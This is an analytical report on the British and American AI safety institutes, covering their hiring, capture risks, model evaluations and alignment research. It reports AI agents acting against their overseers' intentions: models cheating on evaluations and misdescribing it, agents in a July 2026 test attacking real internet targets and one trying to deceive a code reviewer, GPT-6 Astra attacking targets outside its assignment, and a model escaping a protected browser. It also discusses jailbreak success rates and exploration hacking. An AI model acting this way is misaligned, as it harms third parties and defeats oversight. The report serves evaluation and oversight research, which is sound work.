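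The law lets the commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. The commission normally treats such appointments as exceptions, but for the institute it tried "class approvals", which cover a whole type of role in advance. These let the institute hire a small number of people within set limits, provided that it gave candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and reported on how it used the approvals. The commission later increased the allowance and offered the method to other organisations. It publishes the senior appointments, so outsiders can check those.

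Fast hiring has drawbacks here too. The commission describes exceptions as a means of getting specialist skills "for a fixed period", which suits a short stint better than a career. Hiring without open competition may also favour people existing staff already know, who in such a small field will often be former colleagues from the same few companies and universities.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. But the highest level of British security clearance usually requires ten years or more of residence, and even the lower levels usually require two. A newly arrived expert on a model may therefore be unable to see secret intelligence about who might misuse it.

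### Where the researchers came from and went

The careers of senior staff give a more direct test of whether expertise moved, because a budget can pay for anything.

| Person | Background | Role | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Chief Scientist, UK institute | Left by November 2026 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief Technology Officer, UK institute | In post in June 2026 |
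| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Head of safety, US centre, 2024 to 2026 | Adviser to the US centre; board of the OpenAI Foundation; leads the Alignment Research Center |
| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford, Google DeepMind | Research Director, UK institute | In post in June 2026 |
| Yarin Gal | University professor | Research Director, UK institute | Left by November 2026 |
| Xander Davies | Harvard University | Head of a red team, UK institute | In post in May 2026 |
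| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Interim Director, UK institute | Returned to GCHQ in August 2026 |

Few people moved from the companies to government, but they included some of the best-known people in alignment. Irving recounts in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before he took his first government job in 2024. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). There he was one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers train it to give better ones. ChatGPT depended on that technique. For about two years, the US centre's safety work was led by someone who had helped to create the main method it would need to judge, which gave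 it an understanding it could not have gained from reading company reports. Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, brought a different kind of knowledge.

Some recruits came from universities and might otherwise have joined a company. Davies, who was 25 when The New York Times interviewed him, came to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His red team attacks models to find ways past their safeguards. Recruits like him are evidence that governments have built their own expertise, but not that expertise has left the companies.

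People leaving the institutes are harder to track, because employers announce new hires more fully than departures. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the UK institute's creators, left the civil service in August 2024. By November 2026 AISI listed both Irving and Gal as former staff. Such a departure doesn't show that the expertise has gone back to a company, since a professor may return to teaching. Christiano is the only person in the table with a documented post connected to a company after serving in government, but his main job is at the Alignment Research Center, which works on theoretical approaches to alignment.

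The UK institute's directors have mostly come from inside the state. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that the founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a more senior post in DSIT and that Beaumont of GCHQ replaced him. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) names the next director as Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser who helped set up the institute. Its new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, had spent a decade in government departments. Officials and advisers ran the organisation, though company veterans held top scientific and technical posts. After Irving left, at most two of the senior leaders listed in June had worked at a frontier company: Leung, and Summerfield, who had been at Google DeepMind as well as Oxford.

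### One company beside two institutes

In August 2026 Anthropic said it had moved roughly 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, about one and a half times the UK institute's entire technical staff. The same month Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July. At that rate, the company earns the equivalent of the UK institute's £66 million in about twelve hours and the US centre's $10 million in under an hour and a half.

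These numbers exaggerate the gap in some ways. Anthropic's engineers protect the company's own systems and customers, which is different work from judging whether a model is dangerous. Checking a model also costs much less than building one, just as the American road safety agency has never needed a carmaker's budget. But the numbers also understate the gap, because a company studies its own models while AISI has to follow every company's. AISI lists seven research areas, from cyberattacks to chatbots' influence on people's opinions. A hundred specialists spread evenly across them would make teams of about 14, each dealing with new models from several companies.

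A team of 14 can find a serious flaw that 150 engineers missed, especially if it looks for something they didn't. But it can't repeat all of a company's tests, so it has to choose which claims to check and accept the others, at least for now.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it should be checking. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. A rule may be worth millions to each of a few firms while costing each member of the public a few pence. The firms lobby hard, the public barely notices, and the rule ends up favouring the firms, even if nobody takes a bribe.

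Capture can happen when officials go easy on a company they hope to join, when they trained with its staff and have come to regard the same things as normal, or when the company is their only source for the facts they need. Neither institute issues licences or fines, so a company has less to gain from influencing them than from influencing a regulator. But it might still want a favourable report, silence about a bad one, or advice to ministers that no new law is needed.

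The prospect of a job at an AI company could plainly influence how institute staff treat the companies. The UK institute hires people at a fraction of their market value, some of them for fixed periods, and the firms most likely to want them afterwards are the ones whose models they test. Christiano has a different potential conflict of interest. He still advises the US centre, which has an agreement to test OpenAI's models, while serving on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. Both institutions may benefit from his advice, but his duty to the foundation could conflict with what he tells the centre. None of this shows that anyone has softened a finding, and evidence of that would be in the tests rather than in staff records.

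Officials can also have financial ties to the companies, and the UK institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, set a good example in dealing with his. He was an early investor in Anthropic, and after joining the institute he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The New York Times reported that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023, so selling probably cost him a fortune.

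It is harder to judge whether staff share the companies' outlook. Irving, Leung and Christiano all spent formative years at OpenAI. Leung was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser when The New York Times interviewed her in May 2026, so a former OpenAI employee was shaping both the tests and the advice based on them. But former employees do not always defend the company. In his 2026 lectures, Christiano called for a slowdown and put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers built the technology as fast as they could. The UK institute told Burnham much the same about the limits of current safety methods.

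A sceptic could answer that alarm about takeovers is common inside these companies too, and that people who share it will look for catastrophic dangers and give less attention to privacy or consumer fraud. The institute's seven research areas give this argument some support, although its work on human influence and society's resilience goes beyond catastrophic dangers.

The records support capture through information more than any other kind. According to The New York Times, researchers at the UK institute (AISI) do not receive information about how companies train and create the leading models. AISI says its close collaboration with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts could be accurate if companies explain their methods in conversation but withhold the data and details. Even so, the companies choose what to explain, and officials can't inspect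 the training data to find out whether it caused a dangerous behavior.

Public bodies can depend on the companies for tools as well as facts. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government is putting in £100 million, so the companies' contribution may be worth twice as much. The credits may help the lab detect an outbreak sooner, but the companies could withdraw them.

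Industry has lobbied for more money for the institutes that test its models. OpenAI asked American policymakers to increase funding and support for the US centre, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts the UK institute's £120 million as a win because the trade body had requested a larger budget on industry's behalf. Stigler's theory gives reason to be suspicious of this lobbying, but there is also an innocent explanation, since developers gain from free expert testing and from customers who trust the results. The two explanations are hard to separate while the institutes have no power to stop a release. The innocent one would look much stronger if OpenAI and techUK kept asking for bigger budgets after Parliament or Congress had granted that power.

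The main defence of hiring from the companies is that some of the skill exists nowhere else. The Civil Service Commission accepted the institute's case that government did not have it, and only a handful of organisations have ever trained a frontier model. A state that refused to hire their former staff would avoid some conflicts of interest, but it would lose the people best able to notice when a company's explanation makes no sense, and would have to take more of what it was told on trust. Removing the risk of capture through jobs would therefore worsen capture through information. The information problem is better documented, so the governments were right to hire.

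That defence is about people arriving and has little bearing on people leaving. A state has acquired a skill when it can still use it after the person who brought it has left. That requires successors who learned on the job and have reasons to stay. The UK institute has a much better chance of this than the US centre because it has about a hundred specialists, compared with a few dozen at most. But in November 2026, AISI's careers page listed Irving and Gal as former staff and showed no technical vacancies, so any successors would have to come from existing staff or future hiring.

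## What the institutes' published model tests found

The tests these specialists have published are the best public evidence of what they can do. The UK institute's first results, in May 2024, came from science questions and small computing tasks, including hacking puzzles for students. In its latest results, in December 2026, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network on every attempt they completed. The tests that matter most here are those that revealed something the developer had not reported or led it to change a release.

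### How a test works

Testers start with a harm that worries them and choose tasks a model would have to complete to help bring it about. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* lists two priorities for misuse: chemical and biological weapons, and cyberattacks. For biology, the institute wrote questions a scientist might ask during a project. For hacking, it used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. Training data may include solutions to public challenges, so in 2024 AISI added ten private challenges to the 95 it had borrowed. The models did about as well on the private set, so they probably weren't reproducing memorized solutions.

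Next, testers elicit the model's abilities by connecting it to a scaffold, software that lets it run code, edit files and use ordinary hacking tools. The institute checked its 2024 scaffold on a public benchmark, where it scored 25%, compared with 32% for the best published rival. Testers also decide how many tokens (words or fragments of words) a model may use on a task. Some of the institute's hacking tests stop at 2.5 million tokens and others at 100 million, and a model can look much more dangerous under the higher limit.

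A model's responses vary, so testers repeat each task, and the score depends on how they count successes. In 2024 the institute gave each model three tries at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any try succeeded. Under that rule, a model with a 50% chance of success on each try would solve 87.5% of challenges (1 − 0.5³). The rule suits a test of danger because an attacker with unlimited tries needs to succeed only once.

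Interpreting a score also requires a human comparison. For the biology and chemistry questions, the comparison was with specialists who had PhDs or relevant work experience and could search the web and spend up to an hour on each answer. Testers rate hacking tasks by how long an expert would take to complete them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that the institute timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those, so the human comparison is weakest for the longest tasks, where the models' results are most impressive.

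Grading a hacking challenge is easy because an answer either matches the hidden text or doesn't. Written answers are harder to grade, and the institute used another AI model to mark them. In 2024 that grader passed fewer than 1% of the answers that human experts had failed. It was less reliable on partly correct answers. Its agreement with the humans was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

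Testers then have to check that a success was genuine. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution. Asking the models did not help much, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Staff therefore read the records by hand before publishing a capability result. They did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so they still depended on OpenAI for that.

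The testers share their findings with the developer, and in 2024 each company received the detailed findings on its own model. Early notice lets a developer fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but it also gives the developer time to prepare its response to bad news.

### The results of 2024

The institute's first published results covered five models already on the market, which it identified only by colour. Several did about as well as the human experts on more than 600 biology and chemistry questions. The best solved over half of the hacking challenges written for school students but struggled with those for university students. Two completed between 20% and 40% of software tasks that take a person under an hour, and neither finished any of the longer ones.

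The results on safeguards were worse for the companies. Most models usually refused direct requests for harmful information, although one complied with up to 28% of the institute's private questions. When the institute used simple attacks it had devised, every model it tested this way complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The attacks didn't noticeably reduce the models' accuracy on harmless questions, so their answers to harmful ones may well have been correct too.

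The tests showed real expertise, since government staff had written the questions and the attacks. But the results didn't name the models, so readers couldn't compare them with the companies' own claims. The models were also already public, so the tests couldn't have delayed their release. The institute cautioned that its work gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe".

The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, and the institutes published the results on 19 November, four weeks after the release. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the exercise joint, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes the institutes' description of "separate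 but complementary tests". An advantage of separate tests is that a second team may elicit an ability that the first missed.

In biology, the model matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences when it had specialist software. Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that result and also considers the findings on safeguards alarming, though the group campaigned for stronger AI rules. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* acknowledges the testing by both governments and by METR, a private evaluator. The institutes' full report, US AISI (2024), gave outsiders far more detail, including hacking success by category and the instructions for its automated grader, so other researchers could look for faults in the method.

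The joint report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) again kept their hacking tests separate, each with its own method, results and list of improvements to make. The UK tests covered everything from finding software flaws to planning and carrying out an attack. Neither the o1 tests nor those on Claude led to any publicly known delay.

### Chinese open-weight models

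The institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's help. In 2025 the US centre evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that when testers used a common method of getting past safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models the centre had chosen. DeepSeek had no part in deciding what officials tested or published. The centre's stated interest in the success of American AI is a reason to check its choice of tests and comparison models, and others can do so because the weights are public.

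In July 2026, the UK institute, AISI, tested how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. From the results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate, which no single developer is well placed to produce, gives ministers a rough idea of how long a company's decision to restrict a dangerous model will protect people.

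The two institutes tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together that month. According to AISI, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on hacking. Britain's participation makes the result harder to dismiss as American salesmanship. The joint test also shows that the two institutes could still work together after both had changed their names and priorities.

### The 32-step network attack

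Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time, whereas an intruder in a company's network has to use many in sequence. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, also criticises them for being unrealistic and leaving out the monitoring that defenders use. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over. The institute estimates a human expert would need 20 hours.

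In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the multi-step test, in three of ten attempts with 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025.

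Anthropic later supplied a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, the institute reported in May, and the success rate had apparently doubled. But ten attempts are very few. The Wilson interval, a standard way of putting a range around a success rate, shows how few. If p is the share of successes in n attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

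(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For six in ten, it is about 31% to 83%. A true success rate of 45% would be consistent with both results.

Overlapping ranges don't rule out a real difference, so the two results need a direct comparison. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. The institute would have needed roughly 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

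| Simulated network | Model | Attempts solved | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 74–100% |
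| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview was probably better than the April version. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which the April version had failed to finish. The institute sensibly concluded that a company can change a model's abilities considerably without renaming it. An official who tests an early version may therefore underestimate the one that customers get.

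Neither range had active defenders or penalised a model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already entered. Within that limit, the result supported Anthropic's claims about the model, and Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, treated it as independent backing. This backing was useful because, as Epoch AI notes, sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggeration. However, confirming a company's claims is weaker evidence of expertise than discovering something new, and Anthropic had judged the model dangerous enough to need special precautions before the institute published anything.

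The institute's comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models was more original. Neither company could have made one that the other would trust. On expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, which the institute reported as three of ten by May. So Anthropic's model was not uniquely dangerous. The Decoder reports that the institute saw hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

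Meanwhile, the tests were becoming too easy to measure progress. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting only tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a tight token limit, so the institute could tell that the model had exceeded the trend but not by how much.

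### The incident of July 2026

Harder tests for more capable models also put more strain on the institute's own security. On 21 July 2026 it described a test in which staff had set up a hacking task wrongly, making it impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. Nothing leaked, and the institute said it had strengthened its systems.

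Four days later, agents in another test began acting against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer who had to approve it. The reviewer rejected the code, and investigators found no resulting harm.

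The behavior occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the activity traced back to one agent, and later agents picked up material it had left behind.

Staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Nobody had built monitoring for the agents while they worked. Once staff understood what was happening, they shut everything down within about an hour. The institute admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Some task instructions were again faulty and led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, although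 other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

OpenAI maintains that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But Out-Law, citing the institute's 35-page technical account, reports that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. A person hired to test a company's security would know without being told not to attack third parties. The institute had wrongly assumed much the same of models with alignment training.

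The public learned of the incident on 4 August, when Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered it alongside a similar disclosure by another tester. In its report, the institute blames its own monitoring and decisions, and says a member of the public stopped the worst of the damage. These details fit poorly with some commentators' suspicion that it was a stunt to advertise the models' power.

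The episode was valuable as a finding about models, because the institute had never before seen an agent deceive real people in pursuit of a task without anyone prompting it to. But it reflected poorly on the institute's competence, particularly so soon after the earlier alert. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures of their own in July, so the institute was no more careless than the companies it was checking, but a public body that asks for models without their filters needs a better record than theirs. The institute promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and arranged for METR to review the incident. In October it published an account of its security changes and an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

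### A result that contradicted OpenAI

The institute used what it had learned from such incidents to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Staff placed the model in a simulated internet and watched whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. It carried out a complete attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, and all the attacks stayed inside the simulation.

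OpenAI had reported the opposite pattern. It too had built a test from the lessons of an earlier incident, the July attack on Hugging Face, to see whether a model given a hard or impossible task would exceed its permitted scope. OpenAI said at the launch that, without the released product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. It called Astra its most aligned model.

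Both sets of figures can be accurate, because the two organisations tested different situations. OpenAI's training may have covered cases like those in its own test better than cases like the institute's. OpenAI had partly anticipated this problem when it added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

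The institute named as its result's main limitation that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved more freely than it would have with real targets. OpenAI's result may have a similar problem, since a model that recognises a test might also behave better than usual. Another weakness of the institute's test is that when Astra asked for permission before attacking, as it often did, an automatic reply told it to use its judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, and a lenient reader might agree. But when the institute rewrote the instructions to allow only listed, local targets, Astra still occasionally attacked others.

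This is the clearest published case of an institute adding to a company's account of its model. A customer who read only the launch announcement would have thought Astra stayed within bounds better than its predecessor, but government staff had evidence that it was several times worse in some circumstances. They published that evidence on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards are designed to block such attacks, so the finding wasn't necessarily a reason to withhold Astra, but the public couldn't consider it before the launch.

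### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. Staff had built it over five months with the American security company SpecterOps and had not planted a route to the target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

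GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardened cyber range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts it completed; an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A perfect score in 12 attempts is consistent with a true success rate as low as 76%, but this time the gap between the old and new models was too wide to be explained by chance. The two Astra models differed mainly in time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute also saw both models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges.

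Another set-up error, a wrongly configured router, let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's acknowledgement that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". The network was also small, had no cloud services or human defenders, and lacked one important Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. So the result doesn't show that either model could break into a well-run company from outside.

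Other conditions made the test harder than real life. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports the Cyber Security Centre's view that many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy. The institute thought a better scaffold, a larger budget or human help would improve the models' results. It described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Because of what happened in July, the institute ran the test without internet access and monitored the models separately.

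The British result could not have surprised OpenAI. In September the company had already rated GPT-6 Astra "critical", the highest level on its own scale for hacking risk, after an investigation in which the model broke out of a protected browser. It described that investigation before the British result appeared. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* treats Zero Energy as support for the company's rating. The test was therefore a confirmation, like the test of Mythos Preview, although no company had published a result on this network.

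The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model days later, in the middle of the month. Four days is long enough for 12 attempts of about 15 hours each if they run side by side, but it leaves little time to investigate anything odd. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that the public version has stricter safeguards and that wider access requires extra security checks. The company did not say whether the British test had influenced either measure.

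The government made more visible use of the result. Burnham had seen it before he called on 30 November for a line in the sand, and the Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy technology chief, expected open-weight models to have similar abilities during 2027. His forecast fits the institute's estimate that these models are four to seven months behind. If that gap held for attacks this complex, they would reach this level between January and April of that year. In 2023, ministers would have had to ask a company for this advice.

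### The American tests nobody can read

Outsiders can scrutinise very little of the US centre's work. By May 2026 it had done more than 40 evaluations. At least three of these are public, covering the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and DeepSeek's models. Even if another five were public, the centre would still have kept at least four in five private. It has since published evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

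Some of this secrecy is justified, because the centre tests unannounced models and draws on classified knowledge. But after o1, every evaluation on that list is of a Chinese product. The centre may have found serious faults in American models and persuaded the companies to fix them, or it may have found nothing the companies didn't already know. The total of 40 is consistent with either. It shows that the staff were busy and that companies kept sending models, but a single report that the public could read on an unreleased American model would be better evidence of whether expertise moved outside the companies.

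### Effects on releases

None of the British or American tests has led to a publicly known delay, restriction or withdrawal. This is partly because the results of the main tests of closed models were published after the developer had announced or released the product, in one case four weeks after. A company can act sooner on results it receives privately, but outsiders will know only if the company or the institute discloses it.

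Private influence seems most likely on safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of work on more than 30 systems. The institute's testers bypassed the safeguards of every system, but the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement and says the institute works with developers to find and fix weaknesses before wide use. The companies' own security teams were working on the same problem, and the published figures do not separate their contribution from the institute's.

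## Research the institutes did or funded themselves

Research gives the institutes a better chance of adding knowledge than repeating a company's checks does, because their own staff choose the question. A public tester who repeats those checks can end up learning nothing the company didn't already know. The UK institute has written testing software, planned and funded alignment research, and run very large experiments on how AI changes people's minds. Most of this work needed less help from the companies than the model tests did.

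### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute wrote its own software for testing models, called Inspect, and has let anyone download and modify it since May 2024. Inspect sets a model tasks, gives it tools, records what it does and marks the result. A tester writes the tasks and the scoring rule once, then runs them on different companies' models by changing a name in a command. The institute's documentation shows this working on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models through the companies' public interfaces.

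More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, and a companion collection has over 200 ready-made evaluations. Other governments use the software, and METR, a private evaluator, has built its own testing platform on it. Apollo Research, another private evaluator, replaced its in-house framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly because Inspect already had secure sandboxes, closed environments where an agent can run code without affecting anything outside.

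In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research said it expected switching to Inspect to mean losing control over design decisions and taking on complexity that its narrower tool had avoided. It switched anyway, giving up a tool that already worked, which is better evidence of Inspect's quality than a count of downloads. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, founded an outside organisation, Meridian Labs, but the code is public, so the institute can keep using and improving it even without him.

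The Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, covers the rest of the institute's testing system, including how to log calls to the companies' models and how to run the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. It advises testers to match containment to the risk of the work. The institute failed to do this five weeks later, when its agents attacked real targets on the internet.

Inspect is a clear example of a method that government staff devised and others adopted. It doesn't improve anyone's access to models, however, so a tester who wants one with reduced safeguards still has to ask the developer.

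### Safety cases and the alignment agenda

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer divides one broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. If a claim has no evidence, readers can see where the argument fails.

The institute's alignment team sketches such arguments before the evidence exists, to find the gaps in them. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), written by a member of the team, explains the method. Researchers break a broad safety claim into sub-problems, work on them in parallel and judge the answers by mathematical proof or experiment. The team hopes many gaps will turn out to be ordinary problems in fields such as theoretical computer science, so that it can pay specialists who have never worked on alignment to work on them.

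Its main example is debate, a training method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, when he was at OpenAI. The method is meant for systems so capable that people can't easily judge their answers. Two AI systems argue about a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. For example, if one system claims that a long program has no security hole and the other points to the line with the hole, the judge has to check only that line. If lies are easier to expose than to defend, the systems should learn to be honest.

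*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on this. The sketch imagines an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. The developer's argument needs four claims to hold:

1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. Being good at debate implies that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest once it is in use.
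4. The company can tolerate some errors in the work it gives the agent.

The second claim looks the most fragile, since a system might win by misleading the judge. Pfau's talk also covered exploration hacking, a threat to training in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours so that training cannot reward or punish them.

The person who came up with debate brought the idea into government, and AISI added an account of what would have to be true for it to work. That account is useful to companies that want to try the method and to officials who have to judge whether it succeeded. But the conditions it lists still have to be proved, and nobody has yet used debate to make a frontier model safe. AISI also wants research on guarantees about a model's worst behaviour, and on mathematical descriptions of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

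### The Alignment Project

The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay outside researchers to work on such gaps. It began with over £15 million. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund had grown to £27 million when the first grants were announced in February 2026. Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries had sent in more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The 60 winners got grants of £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of about £450,000. Other support included cloud computing credits worth up to £5 million, as the technology news site DIGIT reported at the launch.

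Many of the recipients are new to the field, as the institute wanted. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules, incentives and memory could shape the behaviour of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Benjamin Van Roy's project to model mathematically how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi's project on what data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

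The funders include four large technology companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough for roughly 12 grants of average size. Other funders include Canadian and Australian public bodies, the charity Schmidt Sciences, and the British public research funders UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

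Companies that pay for research into the dangers of their own products might steer it away from awkward questions. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* denies any influence on the selection and says the money would fund more of the projects that had already passed review. The timing makes this believable for the first round. The fund would have had over £21 million without OpenAI, so the company couldn't have closed it by withdrawing. OpenAI would have more leverage over a later round if the organisers were counting on a second gift while they chose the topics.

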